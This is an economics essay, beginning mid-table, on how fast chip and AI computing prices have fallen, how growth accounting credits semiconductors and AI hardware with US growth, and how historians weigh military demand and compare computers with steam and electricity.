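| 2000–2004 | −48% | −42% | −50% |
| 2004–2009 | −26% | −46% | −29% |
| 2009–2013 | −6% | −42% | −7% |

(All figures are annual rates. Flamm's periods differ slightly, starting in October 2001 and ending in July 2014.)

The choice of quality measure explains much of the difference. When Byrne and colleagues used technical features to measure quality, their own index fell by only 14 percent a year after 2009. They think such an index misses real progress, because clock speeds had stopped rising while designers found other ways to make chips faster. Flamm replies that a few technical features explain 99 percent of the differences in test scores, and that some features matter to buyers or to production costs in ways the scores don't capture.

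Flamm also tested whether Intel had begun giving hidden discounts on older chips, which would make its list prices misleading. If it had, shop prices should have diverged from list prices. Flamm compared the two for 163 Intel processors and found no change in their relationship after 2006. This is evidence against hidden discounts, but the shop price data end in January 2011, and the two indexes differ most after that. Large computer makers may also have received discounts that never reached the shops.

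A simpler calculation gives a result between the two, with the price of a unit of performance falling by about 31 percent a year. The average list price of Intel's new desktop chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and their performance rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 (0.89 ÷ 1.29 = 0.69). The index by Byrne and colleagues falls faster because it gives extra performance a very high value. In their estimates for 2006 to 2013, a chip that was 10 percent faster cost 22 to 31 percent more. Buyers may have been willing to pay that much more for the fastest chips, but a fall of 31 percent a year is closer to the change in the cost of computing itself.

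The evidence for a slowdown is stronger outside microprocessors. Korean price indexes for DRAM were roughly flat from the end of 2011 to the end of 2016. Companies that buy chips from foundries, including Nvidia and AMD, complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper at 20 nm. Both skipped that generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one.

Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling, and the cost of masks may explain the difference. A set of masks for a 14 nm chip cost $10–18 million. That adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer if the masks are used for 5,000 wafers, but only $100 to $180 if they are used for 100,000. Intel made hundreds of millions of processors a year from a few designs, so it could still save money with a new process when smaller customers could not.

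Intel's figures are also inconsistent. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30 percent a year in the mid-2000s and by 18 percent a year after 2007. In 2015 it instead showed falls of 12 to 18 percent a year up to 2012 and a faster fall after that. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical measure. The worked example of 22 and 14 nm uses the 2015 figures, so the true saving may have been smaller.

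Byrne and colleagues make a good case that the official index missed much of the improvement in microprocessors, and Flamm's argument that transistors were getting cheaper more slowly than before is also persuasive. Both can be right, because designers can make a chip faster without making its transistors cheaper.

### More researchers for each doubling

Each new generation has also needed more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

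research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35 percent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 percent a year. The number of researchers is estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research.

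The main objection is that this measure counts every doubling as the same amount of output. Doubling the 2,300 transistors in Intel's first processor, from 1971, adds only 2,300, while doubling the 42 million in its Pentium 4, from 2000, adds 42 million. If output were the number of transistors added, research productivity would have risen enormously. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, asks why a constant growth rate should be the benchmark. In the 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

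The exponential measure is the relevant one for the price of computing, because a price that falls by 30 percent every year requires the same percentage improvement every year, however many transistors that takes. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so quickly. If so, each doubling would have needed fewer researchers if progress had been slower.

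### The price of AI computing

Epoch AI estimates that AI computing power per dollar has risen by 45 percent a year since 2023. This implies that the price of a fixed amount of AI computation has fallen by about 31 percent a year, which is close to the simple estimate for Intel's processors but only half the rate of the late 1990s. The price fell by about 19 percent in 2024 and 48 percent in 2025, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

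Smaller transistors contributed almost nothing to the gain from Blackwell, which belongs to the same process generation as the H100. Nvidia instead doubled the number of dies in each package and raised the price by less than performance improved. It could do so because silicon is a small part of what buyers pay. If the four largest American designers had received their processor wafers free in 2025 and passed on the saving, the total bill for AI chips would have fallen by only about 4 percent.

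Over a longer period, smaller transistors helped more, but still less than design did. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the sources of a thousandfold increase, over ten years, in how fast a single Nvidia GPU could run AI models.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero | 2 |
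| Smaller transistors (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 |
| All together | 1,000 |

Smaller transistors account for 13 percent of the thousandfold gain, measured in doublings, and shorter number formats account for 40 percent. Shorter formats help so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the circuit about 16 times smaller, so many more circuits fit on the chip. The thousandfold figure is a peak, and the gain from skipping zeros applies only to models that engineers have adapted for it.

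Shorter number formats can't keep providing gains like these. Blackwell already supports 4-bit numbers, so the length can be halved at most twice more, to a single bit, and models become less accurate as the formats get shorter. Future gains will have to come from other design changes or from manufacturing.

Shortages can also keep buyers from benefiting. GPU rents rose in 2026, even though the chips were no worse than before. As with memory in the 1990s, the price depended on supply and demand as well as on technology.

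New processes will still let designers fit more circuits on a die and use less electricity, but they may not make transistors cheaper. A14 is expected to be about 20 percent denser than 2 nm. At the same yield, each transistor will cost more on A14 if the wafer costs over 20 percent more.

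## How much cheaper chips have added to economic growth

Cheaper chips added most to American growth in the late 1990s. Output per hour grew about 1 percentage point a year faster in the second half of that decade than in the first. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) credited about two thirds of this speedup to the production of computers and the use of information technology. Their contribution to growth shrank after 2004. AI chips have since set off another investment boom, but the United States imports much of the hardware, so the boom has added far less to American GDP than the spending suggests.

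### The growth equation

Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting, a method that goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. It splits the growth of output into parts:

output growth = (a × growth of IT capital) + (b × growth of other capital) + (c × growth of labour) + TFP growth

IT capital means computers, software and communication equipment. The weights a, b and c are the shares of national income that each input earns. Labour grows when people work more hours or become better educated. TFP growth is the remaining growth in output.

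Cheaper chips enter this equation through the TFP of the firms that make chips and computers, and through the IT capital of the firms that buy them.

Nobody can observe how much income a firm's computers earn, so economists work out what they would have to earn to be worth buying:

yearly earnings per dollar of computers = normal return + depreciation + yearly fall in price

For personal computers in 1997, Oliner and Sichel put these at 4, 30 and 34 percent, so a $1,000 computer had to earn $680 a year. A building that lost 3 percent of its value each year would have to earn only $70 per $1,000. Because computers must earn so much relative to their value, even a small stock of them can noticeably affect growth. In the early 1990s, computer hardware earned 1.4 percent of business income and the stock grew by 17 percent a year, which added 0.014 × 17 ≈ 0.24 percentage points to annual growth.

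### Why sales are the right weight

An industry's TFP growth adds to national growth in proportion to its sales:

contribution = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's TFP growth

If chip makers' sales equal 1 percent of GDP and their total factor productivity grows by 30 percent a year, they add 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth. Economists call the ratio of an industry's sales to GDP its Domar weight, after Evsey Domar, who proposed it in 1961.

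An industry's TFP growth should be weighted by its sales rather than its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms), even though GDP is the sum of value added. TFP growth of 30 percent means that a chip maker gets 30 percent more chips from the same inputs, including the gases and blank wafers it buys. The extra chips are worth 30 percent of its sales. If value added were half of sales, weighting by value added would miss half of the gain.

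Domar weights add up to more than one because gains pass down the supply chain. In an economy that makes only computers, with chips accounting for 40 percent of their cost, a 10 percent rise in chip makers' TFP gives computer makers 10 percent more chips, enough to build about 4 percent more computers. If computer makers' own TFP also rises by 10 percent, output grows by another 10 percent, for a total of about 14 percent. The weights are therefore 0.4 for chip makers and 1 for computer makers. *New Data on U.S. Productivity Growth by Industry* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2010) puts the sum of the weights for the whole American economy at about 1.8.

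### The revival of the late 1990s

Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 percent a year in 1991–95 to nearly 2.7 percent in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel split the increase as follows.

| Source of the faster growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | Almost 0.5 |
| Productivity in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| More of other kinds of capital | Less than 0.05 |
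| Everything else | About 0.3 |

About 40 percent of chips went into products other than computers, and the gains from making those chips fall under "everything else". Counting all chips, Oliner and Sichel found that chip makers' TFP growth alone added 0.41 percentage points a year to business output growth in 1996–99.

Jorgenson and co-authors reached a similar result, crediting 0.26 points of the revival to productivity in the industries that produce IT and 0.72 points to investment in IT. With newer data, Jorgenson and colleagues compared 1995–2000 with 1960–1995 and found that GDP growth was 1.1 points higher in the boom. IT investment contributed 0.61 points more than before and TFP 0.62 points more, while investment in other equipment and buildings contributed less. Industries that produce IT supplied about 60 percent of TFP growth during the boom. In all of these estimates, investment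 by computer buyers added more to the revival than productivity gains by computer makers.

Economists who made different assumptions got very different estimates of how much the use of computer hardware added to growth. Oliner and Sichel's estimate for the late 1990s is about 0.6 percentage points a year. Karl Whelan, also at the Federal Reserve, got more than 0.8 by assuming that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it. Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they assumed that a new computer takes a year to become productive. Michael Kiley got a negative number because, in his model, installing computers disrupts a firm's work, and firms were buying so many that the lost output exceeded what their existing machines produced. Oliner and Sichel objected that the costs of training and support fall sharply in this model once purchases slow, although even old computer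 systems need a lot of upkeep. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued that greater use of computers had contributed nothing to the speed-up.

The estimates for chip making also depend on prices, because Oliner and Sichel had no direct measure of chip makers' TFP and inferred it from chip prices. If those prices fall steeply while wages and other costs hold steady, chip makers must be getting more output from the same inputs, or they would go out of business. Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink, but Oliner and Sichel found that Intel's margin rose from 20 percent in 1990–95 to 25 percent in 1996–99. Memory makers' margins did shrink in the late 1990s, so the 0.41 points probably include some price cuts that did not come from higher productivity.

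### After 2004

Productivity kept growing for a few years after the technology boom collapsed in 2000. TFP growth slowed among makers of chips, computers and software, but it sped up in industries that use a lot of IT, which make up about two fifths of the economy. Wholesale and retail trade led the gains over the whole period since 1960, as firms such as Walmart connected their cash registers to ordering and delivery systems.

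The revival in productivity growth ended around 2004. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013) that output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.6 percent from 2004 to 2012. The part they credited to making and using IT fell from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.6, and this drop accounts for more than half of the slowdown.

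Faulty price data cannot explain much of this slowdown. If the official index missed most of the improvement in microprocessors after 2004, as Byrne and colleagues later argued, chip makers' TFP grew faster than the official figures show. But most chips go into other products, so computer makers and other customers must have used more computing power than the figures show to produce the same output, and their TFP grew more slowly than reported. Correcting the chip prices would mainly move TFP growth from one industry to another, and would raise the national total only to the extent that American firms exported the chips.

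### The 30 percent claim

Chip makers have used these data to make a much larger claim. *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (Parpala 2014), written for the Semiconductor Industry Association, attributes 30.3 percent of all American growth "due to innovation" between 1960 and 2007 to the industry. An endnote defines "innovation" as total factor productivity (TFP).

In a 2010 draft by Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, chip makers had sales of about 1 percent of GDP, and their total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 8.9 percent a year. This added 0.099 percentage points to annual economic growth. The TFP contributions of all industries came to 0.332 points, so chip makers accounted for 30 percent of that total. Their share is very different when measured against other totals from the same data.

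| Total, 1960–2007 | Points a year | Chip makers' 0.099 points as a share |
|---|---|---|
| TFP contributions of all industries | 0.33 | 30% |
| Positive contributions only | 0.85 | 12% |
| TFP growth of the whole economy | 0.41 | 24% |
| GDP growth | 3.45 | 3% |

The 30 percent is a share of a net total. TFP fell in many industries, including construction, oil and banking, and these declines offset more than half of the gains in other industries. Wholesale trade, retail trade, chips and computers together contributed about 135 percent of the net total, so their shares are not parts of a whole in the usual sense. The third row is higher than the first because it includes the gains from capital and workers moving to industries where they earn more. The chip industry in these figures also makes other electronic components.

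Parpala reports that the industry supplied only 2.9 percent of GDP growth, which was seven times its share of GDP. The paper also states that innovation generated 23 percent of American growth. Multiplying the 30.3 percent by this figure would wrongly suggest that chip makers' innovation produced 7 percent of growth, more than twice the actual 2.9 percent. The 23 percent comes from a later data set that begins in 1948. In the data behind the 30.3 percent, TFP accounted for less than 12 percent of growth.

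Capital accounted for 60 percent and labour for 28 percent. Jorgenson's group kept to this conclusion in later work. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar U.S. Economic Growth*, Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2016) wrote that added capital and labour explain "by far the largest proportion" of growth, a process they call the replication of established technologies.

"Replication" is a slightly misleading name when the capital is a computer. If a bank replaces an old computer with one that is four times as fast for the same price, economists record four times as much capital, although the bank still has one machine. Chip designers and fabs made the innovations behind the improvement, but it counts toward the bank's capital, not its TFP. The 3 percent figure leaves out nearly all of the gains from buying better equipment, so chips have contributed a larger share of growth than that.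 In the late 1990s, IT capital added about 1.1 percentage points a year to the growth of business output, well over twice what chip makers' own productivity added.

### What growth accounting cannot show

Growth accounting divides up past growth but does not identify its causes. Oliner and Sichel themselves called it "a superficial explanation of growth" because it does not model the technical improvements that led firms to invest.

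It also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without better chips. Growth might have fallen by less than the measured contribution, since firms that bought fewer computers would have spent some of the money on other useful things. Much of what a computer earns only offsets its loss of value. Of the $680 that a $1,000 computer had to earn in 1997, $640 covered depreciation and falling prices, and only $40 was a return for the owner. GDP includes all $680, because it measures output before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out or outdated equipment.

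On the other hand, the loss could have been much larger. Walmart's ordering systems need cheap computers, but economists record the resulting efficiency as total factor productivity in retail. The accounts attribute none of such gains to chip makers, even though the gains would have been impossible without chips.

Some gains don't appear in GDP. Web search and online maps are free to use, so GDP includes what advertisers pay for them but not what they are worth to users. When people buy a better phone for the same money, quality-adjusted prices capture some of the benefit, but not the time the phone saves them.

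### When processors stopped getting faster

Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, looked for more direct evidence of cause and effect in *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2017). Around 2005, chip designers switched from making cores faster to adding more of them, so new processors mainly helped programs that could divide their work among cores. Firms had chosen their software before this change, which came as a surprise, so Thompson could compare how firms that relied on such programs fared against firms that did not.

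A firm's total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly for each standard deviation of mismatch between its software and the new processors. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average firm.) This is a large effect, since TFP in the whole economy grew only 0.41 percent a year from 1960 to 2007.

Thompson's result is stronger evidence than growth accounting that faster chips make their users more productive, but weaker evidence about the total effect on the national economy. Firms with suitable software may have taken customers from the other firms, in which case part of their gain was the other firms' loss. The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to software.

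### AI hardware in American GDP

Most estimates of AI's effect on growth in 2025 and 2026 use a different calculation, which adds up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $3 million server rack from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so GDP stays the same. Statisticians subtract the import because they have already counted the rack as investment and nobody in the United States produced it.

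*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three economists at the Bank of Italy, finds that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman did not subtract imports when he calculated that IT equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025.

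| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth (annual rate) | Technology investment minus imports | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate the net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, which is still a lot for a category that makes up about 4 percent of GDP. The category includes all computers and software because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

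The net contribution to growth, after subtracting imports, had almost disappeared by the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent that quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported an earlier estimate of 3.4 percent, which showed investment in information processing equipment rising at a rate of 37.4 percent. Using the revised data, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips.

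Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers. It may also miss equipment that had arrived but not been installed. James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that rising inventories made the biggest difference between the second and third quarters. If some of the imported hardware was still in warehouses, it counted as inventory, and AI's net contribution was larger than Chinn's comparison suggests.

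Companies could not have made most of the matching investment without imported AI equipment, though some reports describe these imports as a loss. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) cited analysts who calculated that the imports took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter. The arithmetic may be right, but growth would not have been 1.5 points higher without them.

AI can also reduce other investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that data centres are drawing construction workers away from other projects, and notes that spending on other buildings has been falling since the start of 2025. Baker also notes that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Firms outside the AI industry had to pay more for the same machines, whereas in the 1990s falling prices led firms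 throughout the economy to buy more computers.

### Where the value arises

Several countries contribute to the value of an AI server. Nvidia and other American firms design the chips. TSMC makes and packages most of them in Taiwan, so its wages and profits there count toward Taiwan's GDP. Memory makers earn their share mainly in South Korea and elsewhere in Asia. The servers the United States imported in 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, but trade statistics assign a server's whole value to a single country of origin. A rack listed as Mexican may contain Taiwanese processors worth far more than the assembly work done in Mexico.

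Much of the price of an AI chip goes to its designer. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, while the four leading American designers spent about $52 billion on components, including roughly $15 billion on processor wafers and packaging, mostly from TSMC, and $32 billion on memory. The figures do not cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest the designers kept well over half of what buyers paid, before the cost of research and staff.

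The subtraction for imports is hard to interpret because when an American company imports a server containing Nvidia's chips, the price includes Nvidia's profit. Statisticians should offset this by recording Nvidia's earnings from its designs as an American export, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that they may not capture all of this income. If they miss some, official figures understate how much the United States earns from AI hardware.

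An imported server also contributes to American output once it is running. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a 72-GPU rack that costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Cloud companies charge $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one out and spend about $0.2 million a year running it. At full use, the rack would pay for itself in five to nine months. Large customers usually negotiate lower prices, so the real payback time is probably longer. When consumers or foreign companies buy the computing power, the sales count directly towards GDP. When American businesses buy it, GDP rises only if they use it to produce more or better goods.

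Growth accounting includes these later earnings, which can be estimated roughly. If half of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the US stock was worth about $100 billion on average in 2025, at that year's prices. If these chips earned 50 percent of their value a year, somewhat less than personal computers did in 1997, their income was $50 billion, or about 0.16 percent of GDP. The stock tripled during the year, a logarithmic growth rate of 110 percent, so AI chips added 0.0016 × 110 ≈ 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. That is close to what all computer hardware added in the early 1990s. If the chips earned as much as advertised rental prices imply, the contribution would be about half a percentage point.

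## What historians say about semiconductors and growth

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold, for $4 million. By 1978 sales had reached $2.1 billion, and the government's share had fallen to 10 percent. Historians agree that missile and space programmes gave chip makers their first customers, but disagree about how much the industry owed to those programmes later. Economists who compare chips with steam and electricity disagree about how much chips have changed the economy.

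### The first customers

Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. But they were small and used little power. In 1961 Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts. Small size mattered little in an office, but a lighter guidance computer let a missile fly farther. The historian Chris Miller, interviewed in *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022), said the first two major orders were for guidance computers, first for the Apollo spacecraft and then for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

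Large orders gave firms experience, which cut their costs. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, cites an estimate that costs fell by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of total output. The price of a chip fell from $50 in 1962 to around a dollar a decade later, according to Miller's *Rewire* (2022). At those prices, buyers got 80,000 chips for $4 million in 1962 and 1.2 billion for $1.2 billion in 1974. Output thus doubled about 14 times while the price fell 50-fold, which works out to a 24 percent drop per doubling. This is only a rough check on the estimate, partly because the later chips were far more complex.

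Mowery's figures show who bought the chips.

| Share of US sales | 1962 | 1965 | 1969 | 1974 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 100% | 55% | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| Computers | 0% | 35% | 44% | 36% | 37.5% |
| Industry | 0% | 9% | 16% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Consumer goods | 0% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| Total sales ($ million) | 4 | 79 | 413 | 1,204 | 2,080 |

The government's share fell because civilian sales grew faster than its own purchases, which rose to about $240 million in 1974. Estimates for the mid-1960s differ, and *History of Computer Communications* puts the 1965 share at 72 percent instead of 55. All the estimates are at 40 percent or less by the end of the 1960s.

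Computer makers were the first large civilian buyers. Electronics (1964) reported that Fairchild, the other pioneer of the integrated circuit, cut the price of some chips from $25 to $5 that year. The cheaper chips differed from the military versions only in the range of temperatures they could withstand. Miller writes that 75 percent of chips went to consumer applications by 1968, but that figure probably includes all civilian uses. It may also count chips rather than dollars, and military buyers paid more per chip.

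Civilian buyers soon set the direction of the technology as well. Intel developed the first commercial microprocessor while working for a Japanese maker of pocket calculators. By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind civilian ones, and in 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to close the gap. It took ten years instead of six, cost nearly $900 million instead of about $200 million, and missed its goals.

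### State orders, competition and Asian factories

In his popular history *Chip War* (2022), Miller gives most of the credit to private firms. Neither Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments nor Robert Noyce at Fairchild was working on a government contract when he invented the integrated circuit. In 1959 researchers working for the military visited 15 firms and laboratories, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, and did not notice that these two were about to create an industry. Noyce thought military research contracts stifled innovation, and he cut prices to reach civilian buyers.

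Mowery puts more weight on how the government spent its money. New firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales. The prospect of large orders gave firms a reason to invest, and Texas Instruments spent its own money to win them. The military also required a second supplier for each chip, so firms had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with competitors. An antitrust settlement in 1956 led AT&T, which had invented the transistor, to license its patents cheaply to everyone. Government policy thus helped create the competition that Miller credits.

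Flamm, reviewing *Chip War* in 2024, objects that Miller skips many other defence programmes. *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, in American Affairs, gives examples. The Air Force largely paid for Texas Instruments' first chip factory in 1961. The optics company Perkin-Elmer drew on its work for spy satellites to build a machine for printing chip patterns, which greatly raised factories' productivity after 1973. Perkin-Elmer's lithography business later became part of ASML.

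All three scholars accept that military demand mattered at the start. Miller writes that the industry might have developed more slowly without it. But computer makers were already buying about a third of chips by 1965, so early military orders may have brought the civilian market forward by some years without being essential to it. Flamm argues that the early lead had lasting effects because firms that started first had lower costs. Irwin and Klenow found that experience seldom carried over to the next generation of memory chips, which suggests that such a lead could fade. American memory makers did lose their lead to Japan.

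Miller attributes Japan's success mainly to careful manufacturing and cheap loans. The government's best-known research programme cost only about as much as one large American chip maker spent on research. American Affairs gives the state more credit, pointing to industry-wide projects organised by the government and the state telephone company. In 1986, under American pressure, Japan agreed to raise its chip prices, which helped Korean firms enter the market.

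Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987 and pressed local business leaders to invest. Singapore backed a company with the same business model in the same year, but that company lost money for years and was sold in 2009. State support alone was therefore not enough, although TSMC might not have succeeded without it. Flamm adds that foundries such as TSMC depended on design tools developed with American government money.

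More firms could compete when factories were cheaper. In 1965, a leading production line cost about $1 million, and 17 American firms made integrated circuits. According to Flamm, such a line now costs around $15 billion, and only three firms in the world compete at the leading edge.

### Why chip makers and users may invest too little

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea of a general purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), with semiconductors as a leading example. Better chips make it worthwhile to invent new products that use them, and those products increase the demand for better chips. Chipmakers and the companies that use chips therefore benefit from each other's inventions without paying their full cost.

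Suppose a chip maker could develop a better chip for $100 million. It would earn $80 million from the chip, and phone makers would gain another $60 million. The combined gain is more than the cost, but the chip maker would lose $20 million. A phone maker may face the same problem with a $50 million design that would earn it $40 million and bring the chip maker $20 million in extra sales. Neither company has a reason to start, and each one's decision not to invest makes the other's project less attractive, since a new phone is worth less without a better chip.

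Phone makers also ignore how their purchases benefit other users. Their orders help pay for chips that car makers and hospitals will later use. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that innovation is likely to be "too little, too late".

By this logic, the military's orders gave chip makers a reason to invest before civilian products existed. The industry's later roadmap helped by letting each side know what to expect from the other. The theory does not establish how large the shortfall is, and it may be smaller when a chip maker captures more of the gains by charging some customers higher prices, or when users share the cost through advance payments.

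### The electric motor and the computer

A new technology may take decades to raise productivity if users first have to invent new products and methods. In Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg's model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, output may even fall at first while firms develop what they need to use the technology.

The economic historian Paul David found such a delay with electricity in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). Power stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s, but he reports that electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899. They took about two more decades to pass 50 percent. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. These factories still worked, so their owners had little reason to replace them early.

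Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change in detail. Builders could now put up lighter, single-storey factories instead of stacking floors around a central engine. Machines could be arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one without stopping the others. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the speed-up. The estimate is based on industry totals because the census records of individual factories were destroyed (*Gains from factory electrification*, 2025).

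David was responding to a remark by Robert Solow in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." If computers were like electric motors, firms were still using them within procedures designed for paper and would see the gains after reorganising. The revival of productivity growth in the late 1990s fits this prediction well. Computers were also too small a part of the economy when Solow wrote to have contributed much.

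### Steam, electricity and information technology

Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to compare these technologies. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) found that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, although James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned so much coal that water power was often cheaper. Steam's contribution peaked after 1850, when high-pressure engines spread.

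The table combines these results with Crafts's earlier estimates for electricity and the 2013 estimates for information technology (IT) by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel.

| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.40 |
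| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| IT, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

Over the periods shown, IT added about 35 points in 38 years, steam 25 points in 150 years and electricity 18 points in 30 years. Crafts concluded that IT had delivered unusually large gains unusually soon, and that people puzzled by Solow's remark had expected too much.

The comparison with electricity is less certain. The electricity estimates stop in 1929, when many uses were still spreading. The figure for the 1920s also includes efficiency gains in factories that used electric motors, whereas the IT figures leave out similar gains at firms such as Walmart. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) finds that electricity spread more widely through the economy but that IT seems more revolutionary as a technology.

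### Gordon's case against the computer

Robert Gordon once argued that using computers contributed nothing to the productivity revival of the late 1990s. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he accepts that computers and the internet raised productivity growth, but only for about a decade.

| Period | US TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
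| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Gordon argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed nearly every part of life. Electricity lit homes and powered household machines, running water spared people from carrying it, and cars replaced horses. Many of these changes could happen only once. The speed of travel, for example, rose from that of a horse to that of a jet by 1958 and has barely increased since. Computers, by contrast, mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work. Gordon thinks most offices had finished replacing typewriters and paper files by about 2004, so the gains ran out.

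In a 2012 paper, Gordon asked readers to choose between two options. They could keep running water and indoor toilets but use only electronics invented before 2002, or keep every newer device and give up the plumbing. Gordon expected almost everyone to choose the plumbing. This choice shows how valuable plumbing is, but it compares one decade of electronics with one of the greatest inventions of a century. Both options also include the computers people already had in 2002, so the choice doesn't measure the value of those computers.

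The productivity figures are stronger evidence. Productivity growth after 1994 stayed well below the average for 1920 to 1970, even though chips were improving extremely fast. But the earlier growth had other causes too, including better education and new roads, so the gap does not measure the difference between the effects of electricity and computers.

### Late gains or missing gains?

One reply to Gordon is that more gains are to come. The economist Chad Syverson pointed out in 2013 that productivity growth in the age of electricity and the combustion engine came in waves. It sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed until 1932, and then sped up again. A lull after 2004 therefore does not prove that the gains from computers are over. The argument's weakness is that the lull does not prove more gains are coming either, and people can always say that they are still on their way.

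Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson give a more testable version in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They argue that new technologies need "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2019). Suppose a firm has a tenth of its staff spend a year redesigning its work around new software. Its sales fall by a tenth, and it appears less productive because statisticians don't count the new methods as output. Later, when the methods pay off, it appears more productive than it is. After correcting for investments linked to computers, they put American TFP 11.3 percent above the official level in 2004 and 15.9 percent above it in 2017. The correction adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth after 2004, so it cannot explain most of the slowdown.

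Statisticians may also miss the benefits of computers in services. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that output per hour in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily grew 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 and 5.7 percent a year from 1990 to 1996, while growth in other manufacturing fell from 3.1 to 2.6 percent. Part of the increase may come from computer makers, which are heavy computer users themselves. Services had over three quarters of all computer capital but showed no such gain. Official statisticians estimated banks' output from their number of employees, so banks' measured productivity could not rise even if computers made them more productive.

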